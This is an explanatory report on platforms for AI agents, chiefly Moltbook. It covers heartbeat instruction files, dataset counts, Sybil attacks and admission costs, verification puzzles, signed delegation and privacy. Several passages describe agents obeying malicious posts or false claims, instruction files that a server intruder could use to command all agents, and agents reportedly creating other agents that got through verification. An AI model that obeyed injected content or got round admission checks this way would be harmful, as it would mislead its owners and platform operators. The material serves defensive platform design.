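# Designing online platforms for AI agents and monitoring what the agents do

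## How an AI agent takes part in an online platform

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as posting a message or calling other software, without a person approving each step. Since early 2026, several online platforms have let agents hold accounts, which the agents use to read, post, vote and send messages. On some of these platforms, agents are meant to be the only members. The best-documented case is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that launched in January 2026 for agents to write in and people to watch.

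An agent's owner is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it. The platform operator is the company or group that runs the platform. Usually neither is directly involved when the agent posts, because the owner set the agent up earlier and the operator's servers respond automatically. Both therefore have to do most of what they can to manage the agent's behaviour in advance.

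An AI agent uses a platform through the platform's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the platform accepts from programs, so it doesn't need the web pages that people see. An API consists of endpoints, addresses that each do one thing, such as create a post, cast a vote or return the newest posts. With nearly every request, the agent sends its API key, a secret string that the platform issued to the account. Anyone who has the key, including a thief, can act as the account.

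### One visit, step by step

Most agents on Moltbook use OpenClaw, an open-source framework by the programmer Peter Steinberger that runs continuously in the background on the owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes its three main parts: a gateway that manages connections and runs tools, a set of "skills" (text files that each define a capability), and a heartbeat, which is a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals to carry out a list of tasks. An OpenClaw agent connects to Moltbook through one of these skills.

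An owner can set up an agent on Moltbook with a single message. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, went through the procedure two days after the launch. The owner sends the agent the address of a file on Moltbook's site, and the agent downloads that file and a few companions. These are instruction files, which the platform publishes for agents to fetch and follow, and they cover how and when to take part. The agent then registers with one request, which requires no key, and receives a key and a link that the owner can use to claim the account. It also copies a short Moltbook entry into its own heartbeat checklist.

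1. The timer fires. OpenClaw's documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour for some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. The software sends the model a fixed prompt to read the local checklist and follow it strictly. The prompt arrives in the place where a message from the owner would otherwise stand.
2. The agent reaches the Moltbook entry in the checklist. If enough time has passed since the last check, the entry directs it to fetch a second instruction file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follow that too. In the version Willison saw, "enough time" meant four hours or more; in early February Moltbook cut it to 30 minutes. Because the agent fetches the file afresh on each visit, the operator can change the routine of every agent by editing one text.
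3. The agent requests the feed. It sends its key to an endpoint, and the server returns a list of posts as structured data. Since a redesign around 1 March the routine has started from a single endpoint called /home, and the first task on the list is to answer activity on the agent's own posts.
4. The model works out what to do. It receives the posts, the instructions and whatever the owner has written about the agent's character and tasks, all as text, and it produces the next action: a comment, a vote, a new post, or nothing.
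5. The agent sends the action. A post needs a title, a body and the name of a community (Moltbook's word is "submolt"). The server may hold it back until the agent has solved a verification puzzle, a task that is easy for a language model and awkward for a person. A vote is a smaller request, since it carries no text of its own.
6. The agent notes the time of the visit. If nothing calls for the owner's attention, it replies with a fixed acknowledgement, which OpenClaw recognises and discards.

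Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* that the chat window hides the heartbeat prompt and the tool calls by default, so an owner may see nothing when the agent reads a page of strangers' posts and answers two of them. The heartbeat still runs in the same session as the owner's own conversation, and what the agent read stays in the model's working context. OpenClaw's documentation now describes an option to run heartbeats in a separate session, which the owner has to switch on.

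### What the web form used to do

By comparison, a person who posts on an ordinary forum opens a page, reads some of it, types into a box and presses a button. This process gave forum designers several benefits that they didn't have to build in.

One was the effort of writing a comment, which takes a person a few minutes and so keeps the number of comments down. For an agent's comment, the owner pays the price of running the model, and can reduce it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a heartbeat run that carries the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments by which model providers usually bill), and a setting can reduce that to between 2,000 and 5,000.

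Agents can post quickly and often because they don't face the effort that slows people down. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median first comment on a Moltbook post arrived 55 seconds after the post. The most prolific account recorded in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) wrote 10,235 posts in two months, or roughly one every eight minutes, day and night. A moderator on a forum for people would spot that account within a day, but its posting rate is at the far end of normal for agents that run on timers.

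A browser also reveals its make and language, its cookies, and the user's mouse movements and typing rhythm. Websites use these traces to tell people from scripts. A bare API request carries hardly any of them, and they would be of little help on an agent platform anyway, because accounts there are supposed to be run by scripts. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, contrasts Moltbook with Instagram, where new users have to confirm that they are human. Moltbook's puzzle is meant to show that a newcomer is not human, but passing it does not show that the agent acts without a person's direction.

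A person filling in a form on a web page can also see the rules beside the box, read the moderator's notice at the top, and notice that the last ten replies all advertise the same cryptocurrency. An agent gets only the fields that the server returns and the text of the instruction files, so it doesn't see rules that appear only on the web page.

The API gives the operator a very good record of what agents do. Every action comes with a key that links it to an account and a time exact to the second or better, and the content is already sorted into fields. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive built from outside the platform, only by reading Moltbook's API. For each post, it holds an identifier, the account, the community, the title and text, any link, the score, the number of comments and the time of creation. Comments include the identifier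 of the comment they answer, so a researcher can rebuild a thread. Account records include follower counts, karma (a reputation score that the platform computes from votes), whether an owner has claimed the account, and that owner's handle on X. Zerhoudi and colleagues also retrieved the result of the verification puzzle and flags for spam and deletion. Researchers who study human forums have to guess some of this information.

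The record shows which key sent a request, but not whether a person or an agent used it. A person can send the same requests by hand, and a reporter from *Wired* did so within a week of the launch by copying the commands meant for agents. Ayan had more than two million posts to work from but could not determine whether any given account was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one.

### Four kinds of platform

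Moltbook is a forum for agents only. Its posts are public, and the accounts that reply are supposed to be other agents. Most research on agent platforms is about such forums because anyone can collect the data.

Other platforms, such as the chat service Telegram, are built for people but also allow bots. Telegram issues a developer a bot token, which works like an API key and which the developer can paste into OpenClaw's settings. The agent can then send and receive messages in chats with people. The platform's operator has to protect human members who may not want an agent in the conversation, a problem that hardly arises on an all-agent forum.

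Agents offer, buy and sell things on marketplaces. Zhang and colleagues list Clawdslist as the agents' counterpart to the classified-advertising site Craigslist. An agent that misreads a marketplace post can cost its owner money, whereas the same mistake on a forum leads to a silly reply.

Messaging networks let an agent send messages to other agents it chooses. Zhang and colleagues give Moltline as an example and compare it to WhatsApp and Telegram. These networks have no public feed, so an outside group could not archive them as Gautam and colleagues archived Moltbook. The operator is probably the only one who can watch for abuse.

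These categories describe how platforms are designed, but agents may use a platform in other ways. Moltbook's skill included a file on messaging from the first days, and the platform also became a marketplace of sorts, which its operators had not planned. Outside developers introduced a scheme called MBC-20, in which an agent publishes a short line of structured data as a post, and a separate website reads the line and credits the account with crypto tokens. Ayan classed 62.8% of all posts up to late March as MBC-20 transactions or close variants. Fewer than 4% of accounts posted both transactions and prose. Designers of forums for agents should expect that a large share of the traffic may not be conversation.

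### Moltbook's history and size

Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. He says he wrote none of the code and directed an AI assistant to build the site. A screenshot Willison took two days later shows 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts on the homepage. Within the first week, more than one million agents had registered. Screenshots of agents that seemed to be plotting against their owners spread worldwide, but reporters soon traced much of this material to people's prompts. A misconfigured database also exposed every account's key to the public for some days.

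Activity peaked early in Ayan's data, with daily comments reaching 4.4 million on 5 February and daily posts reaching 371,221 on 9 February, when 96% of posts were token transactions. By the middle of the month, activity had fallen to a much lower level, where it stayed.

On 10 March Meta announced that it had agreed to buy the site, as reported in Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI division, six days later. The price is not public. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes an internal post in which a Meta vice-president, Vishal Shah, valued the site as a registry that ties verified agents to human owners, which suggests that the forum was secondary.

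Moltbook had earlier added a million accounts in a week, but its growth then almost stopped. On 6 June it reported 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 were "human-verified", meaning that an owner had claimed them. On 1 October, according to Exame, the figures were 2.92 million and 214,000, an increase of fewer than 30,000 registered agents in nearly four months.

Moltbook was still running in the autumn, but with a narrower range of active accounts and topics. Exame collected 24,538 posts from the whole period and found that ten accounts had written 52% of those from June to September, compared with 6% for the top ten in the viral phase. Posts touching on consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% of the sample to 1.1%, while posts on agent engineering rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. These shares are rough because Exame sampled posts at four fixed times of day and sorted them by keyword,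 but the direction is clear. The sharpest change began in June, three months after Meta bought the platform, though Exame does not attribute the change to Meta. In November, TuttoTech's *Meta acquisisce Conductor e integra la startup di agenti AI* (2026) mentioned Moltbook among Meta's investments in agents, alongside a newly bought company whose software coordinates several coding agents at once.

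Imitators appeared within weeks of the launch. Zhang and colleagues list MoltX and Clawk, modeled on X; 4claw and AgentChan, modeled on the message board 4chan; MoltOverflow, for technical questions; and Clawnet, for professional contacts. A directory called Moltiverse counted more than fifty such sites. Zhang and colleagues give no user numbers, and it is quite possible that many of the sites never had much traffic. New sites keep appearing. In October, ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026), an item in a news feed with machine-written summaries, announced The Collectives, a set of discussion boards that its maker presented as an improvement on Moltbook.

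### Why the published counts differ

Studies of Moltbook differ in how much activity they report, sometimes by a factor of five or more. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026), which compares how agents and Reddit users react to being corrected, reports the most posts, although it covers one of the shortest periods.

| Source | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
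| *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* | 28 January to 17 February | about 7.9 million | about 10.7 million |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million |
| Ayan | 27 January to 29 March | 2,194,643 | 11,248,895 |
| Moltbook's own counter, as given by Ayan | up to 29 March | 2,364,747 | 14,283,289 |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January to 14 April | 2,615,098 | 1,213,007 |

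The studies' dates explain part of the spread. Activity was so concentrated in early February that a study's starting day matters more than its length. Gautam and colleagues had posts from 27 January but began collecting comments only on 2 February, three days before the peak.

Limits on requests explain more of the missing data. Moltbook has a rate limit, which Ayan puts at about 100 requests a minute, and returns roughly 100 comments per request. A request for a thread with thousands of comments therefore returns only a sample. Ayan estimates that he obtained 92.8% of the posts and 78.8% of the comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues had the same problem with deeply nested replies, and went back to 7,243 busy posts to collect their full threads.

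Gautam and colleagues collected the 50 newest posts every two minutes, which limited them to 36,000 posts a day. That was enough for March and April, when the median day had 20,421 posts. They estimate that they caught under 10% of the posts on 9 February, but this looks too low, because the archive's total is well above what it could be if most of that day's posts were missing. The archive does lack most comments. It holds fewer than a tenth of the number on Moltbook's own counter, and only 23.8% of the posts that report at least one comment have any comment in the archive. Studies that use it to measure how much agents talk to each other will find far too little conversation.

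Researchers do not get a complete set of posts even when they combine collections. *Interaction Theater* (2026) merged three independent snapshots of 668,000, 290,000 and 214,000 posts into a set of about 801,000 distinct posts. The largest snapshot therefore lacked at least 130,000 posts that were in the others, either because it had gaps or because it covered different dates.

Counts that are too high are harder to explain. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The 7.9 million posts in the table are more than three times the total on Moltbook's own counter six weeks later. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a February homepage that showed about 1.5 million posts. The collectors may have counted some posts more than once, or Moltbook may have deleted spam and lowered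 its counter afterwards. Until somebody checks, totals from these datasets deserve more caution than proportions within them.

The number of agents depends on whether "agent" means a registered account, an account claimed by its owner, or an account that has posted. About 2.9 million accounts have registered, and owners have claimed about 214,000 of them. Gautam and colleagues counted about 176,000 that had published at least one post by mid-April. Newspapers have mostly printed the number of registered accounts, which is the easiest to inflate because registration takes one request. In February, the security firm Wiz found that 1.5 million of the accounts belonged to only about 17,000 owners.

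## Admitting agents and tying them to owners

In its first week, Moltbook gave an account to any program that asked for one, without requiring an email address or a payment. Wiz counted 1.5 million accounts and about 17,000 owners in the exposed database on 31 January 2026, or about 88 accounts per owner. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that registration had no rate limit, so anyone could create millions of accounts with a short loop.

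The ratio overstates how many agents a typical owner ran. Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If the database count included all of them, they made up about two thirds of Moltbook's accounts, and the ratio for everybody else was about 29 to 1. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* notes that linking to a person is optional, so many of the remaining accounts probably had no owner.

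### Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, one party acts through many accounts that appear independent. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term for peer-to-peer systems, which keep copies of a file on several machines in case one fails or its owner cheats. The extra copies give no protection if a single owner runs all the machines. On a forum for agents, the same problem affects anything the operator counts by account, such as votes, followers or complaints.

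Douceur separates an entity, the party that really exists, from an identity, the name it presents. An honest entity presents one identity and an attacker presents as many as it can. Without a trusted authority, a participant can accept an identity only after testing it directly, or because identities it has already accepted vouch for it. A test has to be something that one entity could not do for two identities at once, such as solving two hard computing problems within a time limit. Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

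- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass the test for ⌊ρ⌋ identities (ρ rounded down).
- If the tests happen at different times, one attacker can present any number of identities, because it can reuse the same resources for each test.
- Suppose a participant accepts any identity that *q* accepted identities vouch for. A group of *q* attackers can then vouch for an unlimited number of false ones. A smaller group of *f* attackers can do it too, if together they have the resources of *q* + *f* of the weakest participants.
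- If the honest participants, *C* in number, do not coordinate when they test, even the weakest attacker can obtain ⌊*C*/*q*⌋ identities.

Without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless all participants have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of attackers. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in any large system.

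Moltbook has a central operator, so the result does not rule out a defence there. But an operator that only tests accounts one at a time is in the same position as Douceur's participants. It does better only if it can match each account to a separate party, using something the attacker cannot copy. Invitations from existing members do not provide this, because a few dishonest members can invite any number of false accounts.

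*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* explains why platforms rarely go that far. Certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but Douceur gave no method for checking that each party receives only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check this by hand or in person, and find and cancel lost or stolen certificates. Most of the admission rules below make false accounts harder to create, but not impossible.

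### Registration, owner claims, caps and deposits

Open registration proves only that somebody can send a request. It places no burden on honest users, and people without a social media account or a bank card can take part. But it doesn't stop somebody from using a simple script to register many agents. The operator can limit registrations from each IP address, but an attacker can rent more addresses.

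The anonymity network Tor, whose volunteers run relays that pass on other people's traffic, has for years limited how many relays can share an IP address. A 2007 proposal would have allowed one relay per address. Tor allowed four from February 2023 and eight from the end of that June. Each increase helped honest volunteers who had powerful machines but few addresses, and it helped attackers equally. According to sources cited in *Identity Amortization* (2026), an address cost 50 to 55 euros at the time, which comes to between 6 and 7 euros per relay when eight relays share it. Designers estimating the cost of an attack should therefore ask how many accounts can share each thing the attacker has to buy.

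Moltbook's owner claim goes a step further. The owner follows the claim link, confirms an email address and posts on X. This proves that somebody who controlled that X account accepted the agent on that day, but the same person could have other X accounts. Honest owners need an X account and have to publicly link themselves to the agent.

The claim has several weaknesses:

- Moltbook does not require it for registration, and owners had claimed only about 7% of registered accounts by 6 June.
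- The exposed database held each agent's claim token and verification code beside its API key, so a thief could have taken the ownership of an unclaimed agent as well as the account.
- The check relies on X. Douceur warned that systems which borrow another organisation's identity checks can lose their protection when that organisation changes something for its own reasons. If X made it easier to open accounts in bulk, Moltbook's claims would mean less although Moltbook had changed nothing.

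Requiring owners to claim their agents limits the number of agents only if the operator also caps how many each owner can have. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes Moltbook's policy of one agent per person, which the site enforces through X accounts. The paper also mentions online reports of agents that created other agents and got them through verification. The five researchers ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week from one server. A strict cap would have prevented this unless other people lent them X accounts.

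A strict cap on agents per owner also harms honest users, since researchers and companies have good reasons to run several. Telegram has a looser cap, which lets a person with an ordinary account, which requires a phone number, create up to 20 bots. A platform could also allow any number of agents per owner but show the owner on each agent's profile, which harms these users less than a ban does.

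A deposit or fee proves that somebody gave up money or locked it away. Suppose an attacker expects to gain *G* from an account, the operator catches bad accounts with probability *p*, and a caught account loses a share *s* of its deposit *D*. The attacker's expected loss is *p* × *s* × *D*, so the deposit has to exceed *G* / (*p* × *s*) for the attack to lose money on average. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of agents on a blockchain, applies this reasoning to the stake that an agent locks up before a task. With a detection rate of 80.5% and a loss of a third of the stake, the stake has to be about 3.8 times the profit from cheating. The registration deposit follows a simpler rule of thumb. It is 10% of the job's value, so ten false agents would together have to lock up the full value.

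A forum has no obvious job value on which to base a deposit, and very small fees do not deter anyone. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of agents, has been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements that put the median cost of submitting a reputation record to an ERC-8004 registry at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base, a cheaper blockchain. At those prices, 10,000 false records cost $550 on Ethereum or $27 on Base. Larger fees or deposits fall unevenly on honest users, because five dollars is trivial for a company but significant for a student in a poor country, who may also lack an accepted means of payment. The operator also has a conflict of interest if it keeps the deposits of accounts it bans.

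### What 10,000 accounts would cost

The example below compares these rules for an attacker who wants 10,000 accounts. It assumes that an X account costs between 10 cents and a dollar in bulk, that a person would lend an identity document for $10, and that borrowing money costs 5% a year. These figures are illustrative, and a designer should replace them with current ones.

| Admission rule | What the attacker needs | Cost of 10,000 accounts | Cost of one honest account |
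|---|---|---|---|
| Free registration | 10,000 requests | about $0 | $0 |
| Claim through X, no cap | one X account | about $0 | an X account |
| One agent per X account | 10,000 X accounts | $1,000 to $10,000 | an X account |
| One agent per person, documents checked | 10,000 people willing to lend theirs | $100,000 | an identity check |
| $5 deposit, returned after 30 days, nobody caught | $50,000 for a month | about $205 in interest | $5 for a month |
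| $5 deposit, half of the accounts caught | $50,000 for a month | about $25,200 | $5 for a month |
| $5 fee, never returned | $50,000 | $50,000 | $5 |

The claim through X makes almost no difference unless the operator also adds the cap. The deposit's effect depends almost entirely on how many accounts the operator catches, so a deposit can't replace monitoring. If the operator catches none, the attacker pays two cents per account.

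Returning the deposit also brings back Douceur's second limit, because the attacker can use the same money again. With $5,000, an attacker can open 1,000 accounts, wait a month for the refund and repeat, reaching 10,000 accounts in ten months. If the operator instead holds the deposit for as long as the account exists, the attacker has to keep $50,000 locked up for the same 10,000 accounts, at a cost of $2,500 a year.

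### The verification puzzle

Moltbook can hold back a post or comment until the agent solves a verification puzzle, which does not involve the agent's owner. Wilson and colleagues describe the puzzle as a short arithmetic problem in words, with stray symbols scattered through the text. An invented example is "A lob-st]er sw^ims at twen/ty me-ters a min]ute and sp^eeds up by fi-ve. How f/ast is it n^ow?" The agent has five minutes to find the two numbers and the operation and send "25.00" to a separate endpoint. If it fails or runs out of time, the post stays invisible, and Moltbook suspends the account after ten failures.

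*aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes a more demanding test of the same kind, in which the agent has to answer a dense text within a short time limit. A person reads too slowly to pass, at roughly five tokens a second, and a simple script is fast enough but doesn't understand language. An agent with a language model is fast and understands language, so it can pass. Each challenge has to be new so that nobody can store the answers, but the method can be public.

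Moltbook's version is much easier for people and is mainly an inconvenience to them. Five minutes is plenty of time to read one sentence and add two numbers. *When Agents Talk* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, notes that a person can solve the puzzle by hand or with a model.

A stricter time limit would not solve the main problem, which is that the puzzle shows the sender has access to a language model but not that the agent is acting without a person directing it. A person can write a post, send it through the API, paste the puzzle into a chatbot and return the answer well within the limit. No text-based test can rule this out, because the sender can pass the text to something else.

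The puzzle does little against Sybil attacks either, because one model can solve puzzles for many accounts. If each takes five seconds, the model can serve 60 accounts within a five-minute window. The tests that keep bots off ordinary websites have had a similar weakness for years, because attackers can pay for automated solving. Low Entropy, a personal blog, puts the advertised price at one or two dollars per thousand tests. At that price, solving a test for one post from each of 10,000 accounts would cost the attacker $10 to $20.

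The blog also suggests that such a test can work as a polite request to stay out, which some visitors will respect even though they could get past it. Moltbook's puzzle probably deters some curious people this way, and it stops scripts that have no model behind them. On 31 January, two accounts that probably belonged to one operator published 7,179 spam posts, 4,999 of them within one minute. *When Agents Talk* dates the puzzle to early February, just after that attack. With the puzzle in place, the operator would have needed 7,179 answers, which would have cost little. A rate limit on posts would have stopped the flood more directly.

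The puzzle requires honest agents to make an extra model call and an extra request for each post, and some also lose their posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 60.3% of posts passed verification in the week before 25 February, when Moltbook added the puzzle to its instruction file. In the week after, only 27.6% passed and 66.8% were still waiting for verification. The share that failed fell from 10.9% to 5.6%, so many agents were probably not sending an answer. Posting and spam also rose that week, but Moltbook had changed other instructions on the same day.

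### Personhood credentials and signed delegation

A personhood credential is a digital certificate that an issuer gives each person only once, after checking that the person is real and has not enrolled before. The issuer might check a government document or a biometric scan. World, the best-known scheme, photographs people's irises.

The holder can then prove to a platform that they have a credential without revealing which one. Their software combines the credential's secret number with the platform's name to produce a pseudonym. It also adds a cryptographic proof that the secret belongs to an enrolled person. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one platform, so the operator notices a second registration. The person's pseudonym is different on another platform, so the two operators cannot match the person's accounts by comparing lists.

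This proves that an enrolled person stands behind an account, which an X account cannot do. Honest users have to enrol, but people without documents or a nearby enrolment point cannot. The scheme fails when people sell or lend their credentials, as in the fourth row of the table.

A personhood credential also counts people, not agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an agent has no body to scan and that an operator can copy it at almost no cost. It mentions possible ways to define a distinct agent (model fingerprints, operator statements and money held as security) but leaves the problem open. A platform can avoid the question by asking the owner for the credential and limiting each owner to a fixed number of agents.

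Signed delegation addresses a different problem, which is showing that an agent acts with its owner's permission. The owner and the agent each have a private key, which they keep secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. It works in three steps:

1. The owner signs a statement that the holder of the agent's public key may act for them. The statement can list the platform, the permitted actions, a spending limit and an expiry date.
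2. The agent signs each request with its own private key and attaches the owner's statement.
3. The platform checks both signatures, then checks that the statement permits the action.

With this arrangement, the platform never holds a secret that would let a thief act as the agent. A leak of Moltbook's database would have exposed 1.5 million public keys, which are useless to an attacker. *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026) recommends a related method, in which agents keep no permanent passwords or API keys. An intermediary instead issues them short-lived tokens with narrow permissions on behalf of a real user, and records each grant. Kirk works for Okta, which sells software for managing identities and access, but the advice fits what went wrong at Moltbook.

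Signing requires owners to look after their keys and replace any they lose, and it does not prevent several kinds of attack. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists threats to agent identity, including an owner who denies responsibility, an agent that exceeds its permissions, an altered model, and a swarm of agents whose credentials are all valid. A signed statement is good evidence against an owner who denies responsibility, and it lets a platform refuse requests that exceed an agent's permissions. But a platform cannot tell from the signature which model produced a message, and one owner can sign statements for 10,000 agents. An agent that has obeyed a malicious post will also sign the resulting request correctly.

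Knowing who sent a message is not enough to determine whether the sender had the authority to send it. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents arrange meetings for simulated professors and students. When one agent falsely claimed that a second agent's appointment was cancelled, the second agent often changed its calendar, sometimes after noting that it had not verified the claim. A signature would have identified the sender, but the calendar's owner would still have needed a rule about who could cancel which appointments. Chugh and colleagues therefore put identity at the bottom of a five-layer design, with rules for communication and enforcement above it.

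### Approval after a trial

Wikipedia has admitted automated editors for two decades by examining their work. On the English edition, the person who runs a bot files a public request that describes its task, its editing rate and how closely a person will supervise it. Volunteers on the Bot Approvals Group ask questions and usually allow a short trial, often of about 50 edits. Anyone can inspect the results, and if they are good, the group approves the bot for that task only. The bot's account then receives a flag that lets readers filter out its edits. A new task needs a new request, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions.

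Approval shows that the bot did one job acceptably on a sample and that somebody answers questions about it. It doesn't require a legal name. The operator is usually a pseudonymous editor with a long public record, which is much harder to fake than an X account. Honest operators have to wait days or weeks, and volunteers have to do the reviewing.

This process could not have handled Moltbook's first week, which brought a million registrations, or about 143,000 a day. English Wikipedia, by comparison, has only a few hundred flagged bots. At five minutes per review, Moltbook would have needed about 1,500 full-time reviewers.

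A trial also works best for a program that does the same thing every time, but a language-model agent's behaviour can change when its owner edits a text file. Wilson and colleagues gave agents the same model and routine but different personality descriptions, and their average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words. An owner could pass a trial with one description and replace it the next day, and the platform would see only the change in behaviour.

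The approach therefore suits platforms with few agents and narrow tasks, such as a marketplace that lets agents issue refunds. A larger platform could reserve it for agents that request more powerful permissions and start all other agents with low limits.

### Identity standards in 2026

The most mature standards cover signed requests. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published HTTP Message Signatures, a method for a program to sign chosen parts of a web request, such as the address and the time. In 2025 it formed a working group called Web Bot Auth to specify how automated programs should use these signatures and where they should publish their public keys. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests the same year. A website can tell from the signature that a request came from OpenAI's service, but not which customer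 asked for it. Most Moltbook agents run on their owners' computers, with no company to sign for them, so each owner would have to publish a key.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, completed version 2.0 of its Verifiable Credentials standard in 2025. The standard defines a format for signed statements about a person or thing that could carry either a personhood credential or an owner's delegation. A W3C community group is working on protocols for agents, but its reports are not W3C standards.

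In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents and asked for comments on a paper about applying existing identity and authorisation standards to them. The paper mostly concerns agents inside organisations, where the employer already knows who is responsible for each agent, whereas the operator of an open forum initially does not.

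None of this work gives an operator a way to count independent owners. In May, *Toward Web 4.0* found that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. In August, a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), still listed identity standards for agents among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. A designer can now use an established method to check who signed a request, but must separately choose what to use as a proxy for one owner.

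### The privacy objection

Every method that ties an agent to a named person creates a list of people that somebody can steal or misuse. Moltbook's database exposed owners' names, X handles and email addresses. Kirk describes an agent whose introductory post indicated that it had access to its owner's calendar and home controls. Such a post is more dangerous when a public claim connects it to a named person. Meta has owned Moltbook's list since March and could in principle match the email addresses to Facebook and Instagram profiles.

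From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identities of people who posted. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2012, partly because it restricted anonymous speech.

Personhood credentials are the strongest technical answer to privacy concerns, because the platform learns that an owner is unique without learning who they are. But the issuer still collects sensitive data to verify owners. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting iris scans in the country. Full anonymity also removes one of the main reasons for tying agents to owners, since nobody can contact an anonymous owner whose agent has defrauded someone.

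Another reply is to keep owners' names off the platform. An independent registry could verify owners and give the platform a code for each one. Similarly, anyone can see and report a car's number plate, but a separate authority holds the driver's name and releases it only for specified reasons. With a registry, a breach of the platform would expose less, but the registry would become a valuable target for attackers, and a repressive government could demand the names.

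A platform can also require less information about owners when the stakes are lower. An agent that only reads a public forum needs no owner, and one that posts at a low rate needs at most a pseudonymous owner. An agent that sells goods or handles other people's money should have an owner whom a court can find, so that victims can seek compensation. For a forum like Moltbook, letting owners claim their agents privately and capping the number of agents per owner would provide most of the protection. The public post on X adds little and permanently exposes the owner.

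## Instructions, schedules and feeds

Once an agent has an account, the operator can influence it, but not fully control it, through the instruction file, the heartbeat interval, the examples in the documentation and the order of the feed. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's behaviour on Moltbook as the combined result of its model, the platform's files and its owner's prompt. Of these three, the operator controls only the files.

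Wilson and colleagues measured how much the model and the owner's text affect an agent's behavior. All thirteen agents had the same seven-step heartbeat file: answer comments on your own posts, read the 25 newest posts, comment on three of them, upvote, follow, post "if inspired", and record the time of the visit. The agents still behaved differently. One with a combative personality description used a phrase of disagreement about 33 times per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for an agent with the default description. The agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 took part only in the General community, whereas an agent whose memory the researchers wiped before each session took part in eleven communities. The researchers ran one agent per configuration for one week, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

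### Moltbook's instruction files

Moltbook steers its agents mainly through three text files. The file skill.md explains what an agent can do and how to send each request, heartbeat.md gives the routine for a visit, and rules.md, which Moltbook added in February, lists limits on behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 snapshots of these files, dated 30 January to 5 March 2026, from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Of these, 27 were of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and 2 of rules.md.

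The files mixed technical instructions with social advice. They encouraged agents to upvote helpful posts, correct wrong ones, welcome newcomers and "be the friend who shows up". For most of February they also advised agents to follow others only rarely. One suggested topic was something the agent had helped its human with that day.

An operator can also publish only a list of permitted actions, without advice. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft with three endpoints. One registers an agent, one returns the available actions with their formats, and one carries out an action. If the operator adds refunds, the new action appears in the list, and the agents' owners don't have to change anything. This suits a market, where the owner has already given the agent a goal. A forum operator who wants agents to answer replies or avoid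 certain topics has to write that down.

If agents fetch an instruction file on every visit, anyone who breaks into the server can instruct all of them at once. An agent's owner can avoid this by keeping a local copy and checking changes before accepting them, but the operator's corrections then arrive late or not at all.

### Choosing the heartbeat interval

Moltbook cut the interval between an agent's visits from four hours to 30 minutes, raising the number of visits an agent could make from 6 a day to 48. A shorter interval makes conversation easier. If two agents exchange six messages and each message takes a full interval to get an answer, the exchange takes a day with four-hour intervals and three hours with 30-minute intervals.

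Owners pay for the extra visits. A run with the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens, so 48 visits a day would use 4.8 million tokens, compared with 600,000 for six. The platform also has to handle eight times as many requests.

The interval between visits also has to fit the posting limits. Wilson and colleagues scheduled a visit every 20 minutes, and each agent made about 400 in a week, or 57 a day. At three comments per visit, an agent would try to write 171 comments a day, while Moltbook's files had set a limit of 100 in January. They report that their agents reached rate limits and kept visiting without producing any visible output. An operator can avoid this by dividing the daily limit by the number of visits and capping comments per visit at the result. For 100 comments and 48 visits, the cap is two.

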